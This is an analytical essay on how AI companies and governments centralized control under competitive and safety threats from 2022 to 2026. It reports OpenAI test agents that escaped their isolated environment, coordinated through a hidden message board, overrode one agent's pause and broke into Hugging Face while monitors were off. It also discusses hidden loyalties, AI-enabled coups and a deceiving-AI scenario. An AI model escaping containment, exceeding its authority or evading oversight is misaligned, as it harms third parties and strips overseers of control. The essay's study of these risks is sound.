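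A company can fit two rows of the table at once. If a company fell behind a rival because of its own mistakes, either unity or dissent would seem to confirm the model. It therefore helps to ask, for each event, who decided, whom they consulted, what they gave up and which old practice they repeated.

### Google's code red

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, Google was treating it as a "code red" threat to its search engine. SiliconANGLE (2022), citing the New York Times, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended dozens of executive meetings to prioritize the response.

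Pichai also brought back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019. According to a Times report in the Deccan Herald, they reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans and pitched ideas for adding chatbot features to the search engine. Strategic decisions thus moved to a very small group, and the two advisers Pichai had added already knew Google as well as anyone.

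Google's control over safety reviews became less centralized. The Times, in an article carried by the Khaleej Times, described a company presentation about a "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI technology faster. Google also planned to let the teams developing AI conduct some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

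This fits the prediction that a well-funded laggard takes more risk, since Google's search business brought in about $149 billion a year. It fits the prediction about routines less well, because Google was ready to loosen a safety routine within weeks. Threat may quickly weaken routines that slow a response but leave in place those that would broaden it. However, the presentation described plans and doesn't show how many products passed review that would otherwise have failed.

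In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so one person now led work that two had led before. But the laboratories had overlapping projects that needed the same scarce chips, which is a good reason to combine them whether or not anyone feels threatened. The merger also went against Gilbert's advice to keep a new business separate, because DeepMind had been the more independent of the two. Little public information exists about whom Pichai consulted, which projects ended or how the staff reacted.

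### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, OpenAI was the company under threat. Google's new model, Gemini 3, had won wide praise, and on 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. According to Gizmodo, some employees also moved temporarily to other teams. The press accounts attribute the decision to Altman but don't establish whom he consulted.

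OpenAI postponed its newest projects and returned to the product it knew best, which looks like a dominant response but may still have been the right one. Users were comparing ChatGPT with Gemini, so improving ChatGPT addressed the threat directly, much as discounts helped the typewriter company when the cause was a recession. The decision also carried some risk, because it delayed a source of revenue, advertising. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* cites internal forecasts that OpenAI needed roughly $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

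The code red was the highest level on OpenAI's scale, above yellow and orange, and the company had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality. The scale resembles the separate crisis procedures that Smart and Vertinsky recommended, but OpenAI has not published rules for moving between levels.

By February 2026, several senior researchers and executives had left OpenAI or were leaving. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026) linked this to the shift of computing power and staff from long-term research to ChatGPT. The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times, describes one researcher whose requests ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who considered OpenAI's existing approach, large language models, more promising. Like the technology company that Halinski and colleagues studied, OpenAI was under threat and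 lost someone who wanted to try something different, although this researcher chose to leave.

These departures are only weak evidence against the prediction. The few employees who resigned may not be representative of the thousands who stayed, and staff had some reason to blame OpenAI itself, because users criticized its GPT-5 model when it came out in August.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. This is a clearer case of centralized decision rights than the memo. But any laboratory short of chips has to ration them, and the article doesn't show whether the system began before the code red.

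### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models, working as agents that carried out long tasks on their own, escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the incident is unusually detailed for a company under threat.

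| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | Agents using an internal software service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Someone or something had gained administrator control of that service | Rebuilt the service, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
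| 19–20 July | Suspicious use of credentials, then signs of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and began a company-wide response |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although an internal team had seen it in May.

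Threat rigidity is a poor explanation for this loss of information, because the leaders did not yet know they faced a serious threat. The failure looks more like poor transactive memory, in which one part of an organization doesn't know what another has learned. Competition with other laboratories may have made everyone hurry, but OpenAI's account offers no way to test that.

The restart is a better example of a familiar response, because engineers treated the problem as an ordinary intrusion and outage. They revoked the credentials, closed the known holes and put the service back online. This would have been sensible against an outside intruder, but the intruders were the company's own test subjects, and the tests started them up again. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that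 the old rules were unclear.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it centralized control but did not narrow the information it considered. According to its technical report, teams across the company reported regularly to executive leadership. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and gave two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to independently review the models' behavior. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the work.

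The company also accepted substantial delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI was responding both to the break-in and to preliminary evidence it had found that its upcoming model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

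The events before July support the prediction that companies change their spending faster than their safety routines. OpenAI had invested heavily in software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

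Within about a month of the incident, OpenAI required this monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or testing. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. An embarrassing failure had changed routines that earlier spending had not. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to show that it had learned from the failure.

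Under the part of this reform that OpenAI calls "centralizing" its incident response, common rules will define which events staff must report and who has authority over them. Staff who receive a severe alert are also expected to pause the activity themselves if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff looked at a real warning and let the run continue. The two changes together are close to Perrow's point that organizations can centralize the rules in order to decentralize the decisions.

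### Blame and dissent after the break-in

The 1981 model predicts dissent here because the agents belonged to OpenAI. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures from senior roles in safety and ethics. Neither article shows that the incident caused anyone to leave.

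OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This could be a way to weaken an internal critic. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also gives the opposite case, that moving specialists into the teams that build the systems puts the analysis next to the engineering, as many security organizations have done. The drawback is that no named team is now responsible for judging that a model is too dangerous. Whether the change silenced anyone will be clearer the next time a model crosses a danger threshold.

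The 1981 model also implies that leaders gain by presenting an internal failure as an outside threat. OpenAI partly did this when it called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and stressed that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. But it also wrote that the incident should never have occurred and listed its own mistakes, which leaders concerned only with their own position would be very unlikely to do.

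### An open letter and anonymous doubts

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list saved that day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

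The letter shows more unity between staff and management than dissent. The Decoder notes that company leaders signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI issued a statement of support. In the text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories blame competitive pressure that keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Staff and executives could agree on this because it placed the cause outside their own company. Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some may have feared that their employers would object. The letter's timing is also ambiguous, since its organizers may have started work on it before the public knew about the break-in.

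An earlier letter put more pressure on employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist military demands for looser restrictions on AI. They too named an outside opponent, the Pentagon, but doubted that their own leaders would hold out.

Competitive pressure had already affected one safety commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused, less careful ones could end up ahead. Because Anthropic changed its policy for a stated reason, the case is better evidence that rivalry encourages risk than that it produces rigidity.

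By November, employees were complaining about their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside both companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

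This fits the prediction that failure blamed on the company leads to dissent, and "out of touch" is roughly how restriction of information would look to employees lower down. But people who talk to a reporter are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and nobody has published a survey of the rest. Executives may also have heard the objections and disagreed. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company has disclosed who will make the final decision on these models or whether the doubters will have a say.

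None of these events tests the prediction about firms close to failure, because Google was rich throughout and investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in early 2026. Small developers that ran out of money would be a better test, but journalists report on them less.

### Other reasons for narrow control

AI companies may restrict who has information and who makes decisions for reasons that have little to do with rigidity, such as preventing theft. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, fit on portable storage, and a thief who copies them has most of the product. OpenAI moved the weights of the model behind the break-in to restricted storage, as any careful company would have done.

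Trade secrecy has a similar effect. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company that can't prevent its researchers from leaving has reason to limit what each of them knows. A manager who didn't feel threatened might make the same choice, as with the trade-secret rulings that Asija and Ringov studied.

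Lawyers also encourage silence. OpenAI's outside counsel took part in the July response, and some of the technical experts worked for counsel. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident while the review was under way. A lawyer quoted by ZURB explained that companies publish so little about how they would contain an escaped model because breaking a specific promise can expose them to a claim of deceptive marketing.

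Finally, these companies have grown very fast. A company of several thousand people can't gather everyone in one room to decide what to train next, as a laboratory of 100 can.

If growth were the cause, control would tighten gradually, whereas a threat would tighten it within days or weeks. Fear of theft would explain restricted access to weights and technical methods, but not limits on employees arguing about whether to release a product. Threat rigidity would be more plausible if executives stopped consulting staff about matters with no security or legal risk, such as whether to cancel a shopping assistant. Dated records of who approved such decisions before and after each code red would settle much of the question, but the companies have not released them.

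### When AI does the work

Most research on threatened organizations assumes that leaders need their employees. OpenAI's staff demonstrated this dependence in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days (Fortune, 2024). The staff used their leverage to support a leader, but employees can also use it to restrain one. Six months later, several prominent insiders had resigned and accused the company of abandoning its principles.

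That leverage weakens as AI takes over the work, because a threat to quit matters less if the code will get written anyway. By 2026, some Anthropic employees had largely stopped writing code themselves, according to remarks collected in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. They choose projects and judge results, so the company still needs them.

Leaders with fewer employees may also hear about fewer problems. Suppose each person working on a system has a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 98 percent for 200 people and 33 percent for 20. If a developer cuts its staff from 200 to 20 and replaces the other 180 with copies of one AI model, the copies may not restore the original chance, because they are likely to miss the same flaws as one another.

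AI workers can object too, and some of OpenAI's agents did in July. Several refused to take part after reading the message board. Another recognized that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents wrote these doubts in their reasoning, but no employee saw them in time because the monitors were not running.

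With the monitors on, however, software that reads every agent's reasoning and alerts staff within half an hour might give executives more warning than any human workforce could. AI labor could therefore narrow control while widening information, whereas the threat-rigidity model expects both to narrow together.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to cooperate. They argue that AI that surpasses top human experts could remove this check in three ways: leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and a few people could keep the most powerful abilities to themselves. They consider heads of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

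This argument is about future systems, and there is no example of such a coup to support it. One objection, based on the July incident, is that a leader can't count on agents that ignore their instructions. That objection weakens as developers get better at controlling their models, unless they also train the models to refuse unlawful orders. Another is that an AI company still needs chips, electricity, investors and the tolerance of courts and governments, none of which its own AI can supply. The concern about exclusive access is harder to answer. Some of Mills's sources favored keeping the strongest models inside the companies for safety, which would leave those models' most powerful abilities with a small number of people.

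*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a crisis at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company finds signs that its newest AI system is deceiving the people who oversee it, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. A small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending they continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down, bring in outside researchers and build a safer system.

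The scenario is an illustration and can't be evidence of how executives behave, because its danger and votes are both invented. It also doesn't predict that a small group will choose badly, since nearly the same committee chooses better in the second ending. When OpenAI faced a milder version of the problem in July 2026, it paused and called in outside reviewers. But its agents had already broken into another company, so its leaders had much clearer evidence than the fictional committee, and a two-week pause harmed OpenAI far less than losing the race would have harmed OpenBrain.

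## Governments facing fast AI progress, 2023 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, government officials help decide whether an AI company should keep using a system that may be deceiving its overseers. In the United States, companies were still making such decisions themselves at the end of 2026. The crisis-centralization thesis predicts that governments will take over these decisions as the danger grows. The heads of some AI companies have asked governments to set limits.

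### What to expect from governments

A fast AI transition, in which institutions have months rather than decades to respond, only partly meets Hermann's definition of a crisis. That definition requires surprise, and the transition would hardly be a surprise after years of public warnings. The 1989 definition by Rosenthal and colleagues fits better because it requires uncertainty instead of surprise.

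The 1993 model of 't Hart and colleagues predicts that if a government has a formal chain of command and its officials have months to act, control will move to the top while agencies compete for it. If officials have only hours, for instance because an AI system is spreading across outside computers, the model predicts tighter central control and paralysis at lower levels. Company engineers might then have to act without orders. Leaders may also hold back, fail to decide, or insist that the problem is someone else's.

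Centralizing authority supports the threat rigidity thesis only if danger from AI prompted it. Governments also centralize to help an industry or to win a dispute with a supplier, even in calm times.

### State laws and the White House

California enacted more AI regulations than any other state between 2016 and 2025, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt to override such laws. EPIC holds that neither a president nor an agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

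Preemption would move authority from the states to the federal government, as the thesis predicts. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's recollection that a 2025 attempt would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. A government alarmed by AI would be unlikely to take over the power to regulate it and then not regulate. Supporters of preemption did fear that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back in competition with China, so they may have been responding to a threat from that competition rather than from AI systems themselves.

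### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic looks more like executive control. The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

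The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, considered it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

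This dispute is mainly about who sets the terms for an army's use of a product. Officials worried about depending on a supplier that could influence how its models behave, but a ministry could have the same worry about a satellite company. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that fear of AI centralizes government, though it does show how readily an executive branch can use a security power against a company that disagrees with it.

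### A voluntary accord and no new law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

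The signatories were a president and a handful of executives, which fits the claim that a few people at the top make the critical choices. But they agreed to leave control with the companies. This was strategic evasion if the White House wanted to avoid responsibility, or a deliberate decision to hold back if it believed the companies could manage the risks.

Congress had not decided anything either. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, no new law had followed (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). That is a short time for a legislature, especially with an election in the middle, so this is weak evidence of paralysis.

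Governments' earlier inaction may have been sensible. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. It was less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law could easily have created pointless work. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A government that waits until the danger is clear may have only months left to act, and may grant authority in a hurry.

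### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that the company is a public nuisance and deceived people about safety, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers risky. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state began investigating after the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable."

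Bonta's suit is the clearest response to danger from AI systems among the American government actions described here, and it came from a state. The states had kept some authority of their own, and Bonta used powers his office already had, so this was not informal decentralization. The suit also came four months after the break-in, so it was not a case of people on the spot acting before anyone could stop them.

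OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If the problem is that common, a single rule for all developers would probably work better than a lawsuit against one, which is an argument for federal law. But no such law existed, and without California's suit, OpenAI might not have faced a court.

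### China's export controls and planned law

In August 2020, China added several AI technologies, including personalized recommendation algorithms, to its list of technologies that companies need a license to export. At the time, the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. In June 2023, China's cabinet, the State Council, included a draft AI law in its legislative plan for the year.

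The export controls seem to be driven more by rivalry with the United States than by fear of AI. The planned law may be more of a response to danger. President Xi Jinping said in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, although he said this almost two years after the law was planned. Neither step is strong evidence that authority moved upward, because the national government already had most of it. France and Japan posed the same problem for the thesis during the pandemic.

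### One national project or several

Some proposals go much further than regulation. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The Manhattan Project was the secret effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which is less centralized than the name suggests because it could leave several competing developers in place.

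Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organization, examines what would happen if those developers merged.

One argument for merging AI projects is speed, since a single project could combine all their computing power. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and merging gains it another six. It could then pause for up to a year at the most dangerous point without falling behind. But if China also merges its projects and gains six months, the US lead returns to six months. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

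A single project has fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it is also a more valuable target, so it may attract more serious attacks sooner. Forethought finds it unclear which effect is larger and suggests that the government could secure several projects instead.

Forethought's main objection to merging AI projects is that it would concentrate power. A merger would remove competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and would tie the remaining project closely to the government. With fewer outside experts, someone could more easily build hidden loyalties into the project's systems. Customers would probably also get less access to advanced AI, because no rival would be competing for their business.

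Whether one AI project is safer than several depends heavily on whether other projects could contain a single failure, and nobody has good evidence on that. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of building a system it can't control. If one such system anywhere is catastrophic, five independent projects have a 41 percent chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10 percent for a single project. If well-behaved systems elsewhere could contain the failure, disaster requires all five to fail, and the chance falls to one in 100,000. These figures assume the five projects are independent, but they would not be, since they use similar methods and hire from one another. Competition might also raise each project's chance of failing.

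Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very uncertain. It puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many researchers would. Someone who puts that risk at 50 percent and thinks competition is its main cause could accept most of the same arguments and still prefer a single project.

Forethought also denies that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. The government can also be heavily involved through contracts without owning one merged project. Forethought suggests that a central body could instead approve the training of significantly more capable systems while several companies continue to build them.

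### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

That arrangement resembles what Amodei proposed two years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but set out five principles for a law.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
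- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government could pace the frontier by blocking training or release when the risk was unacceptable.

Amodei's proposal centralizes authority, with checks planned in advance. He wants a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Courts could still hold companies that complied with the law liable for harm. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) writes that states could go further than the federal rules in most areas. This seems to be a change of position from June, when Anthropic's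 *Policy on the AI Exponential* favored "surgical" preemption, which left states free on issues outside the safety functions that a federal law covered.

The waiting period is a fixed rule, so unlike case-by-case approval, it doesn't create a queue of decisions at the top. But it may not delay progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modeled a wait of 60 to 90 days that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the model, this delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if developers kept to it throughout. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain.

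Lifland supports most of the principles but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require a deal with China. On that view, a domestic law isn't enough, however well it divides authority. So far the two governments have agreed only to a hotline for reporting incidents.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb and start-ups can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 40 percent for a company with $50 million.

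In October, Sacks criticized a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that this would eventually include far smaller companies. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million now would cost $10 million in four years and still exceed the threshold. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but Congress could raise the threshold over time. Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

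Sacks had also argued in September that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic did delay its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei pointed out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone may soon fall behind. This interdependence favors a common decision.

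Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different suspicion, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf worries that the industry will police itself, while Sacks worries that the government will police everyone else on the industry's behalf. A law that gave the decisions to an independent agency would address Karpf's worry better than Sacks's.

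### Why reversibility matters more with AI

Emergency powers usually end because the danger passes or because someone can force the holder to give them up. Neither is assured with AI. Infections fell after each wave of the pandemic, but advanced AI will not go away, so there may be no obvious time to hand authority back. Whoever controls the most capable systems may also grow more powerful every year relative to the courts, legislators and companies that could restrain them.

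Suppose a legislature has a 50 percent chance of revoking a power in any year. The power then has about a 3 percent chance of lasting more than five years, and it will almost certainly end at some point. Now suppose the power strengthens its holder, so that the chance of revoking it halves every year, from 50 percent to 25 to 12.5 and so on. The chance of its lasting more than five years rises to about 30 percent:

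0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.9375 × 0.96875 ≈ 0.30

The chance that it never ends is almost as high, about 29 percent, because nearly all the opportunities to revoke it come early. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a review after one year might work, while a review after five years would be close to useless.

Some powers over AI strengthen a government more than others. A national project would own the best AI system, while an agency that blocks a training run does not gain a system. Forethought makes the related point that checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to undo. A government could still abuse a power to block by threatening to hold up the models of a company it dislikes, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes easier to imagine.

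Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a system that has escaped may be impossible to shut down. The value of keeping decisions reversible is therefore a reason to grant narrow powers early, while there is time to correct them, rather than broad ones in an emergency.

### Safeguards and their evidence

| Safeguard | Evidence in its favor | Main weakness |
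|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A Dutch pandemic law lapsed when the Senate refused to extend it | Hungary's government declared a new emergency as the old one was ending |
| Outside evaluators | Outside groups reviewed OpenAI's July incident, and embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic | They may have no power to stop a release |
| Approval by two bodies | The Dutch Senate's refusal shows that a second body can end a power | Northern Ireland's divided government was slow to act in the pandemic |
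| Courts and state governments | One court struck down a designation of Anthropic, and California sued OpenAI | They usually act after the harm |

None of this evidence comes from a government that held emergency powers over advanced AI. The powers that governments held in the pandemic cases also did not make those governments more capable every month.

Evaluators need staff as well as access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that requires an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before a model's release. The center could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. If the center can evaluate 24 models a year and receives 20, each evaluation takes three months on average, including the wait, by the queueing formula used earlier for decisions at the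 top of an organization. With 23 models, it takes a year. A modest rise in releases, which is most likely during a fast AI transition, could therefore let most models through unevaluated.

Requiring two bodies to agree makes wrongful approvals rarer but wrongful refusals more common. If each body wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous requests, and they judge independently, both will approve only 4 percent of them. But if each also wrongly refuses 20 percent of good requests, at least one will refuse 36 percent of them. The resulting delay is tolerable when the request is to extend an emergency power, but dangerous when it is to stop an AI system that is out of control. A law could let either body halt a training run for a few days, but require both to agree to extend the halt or the power used to impose it.
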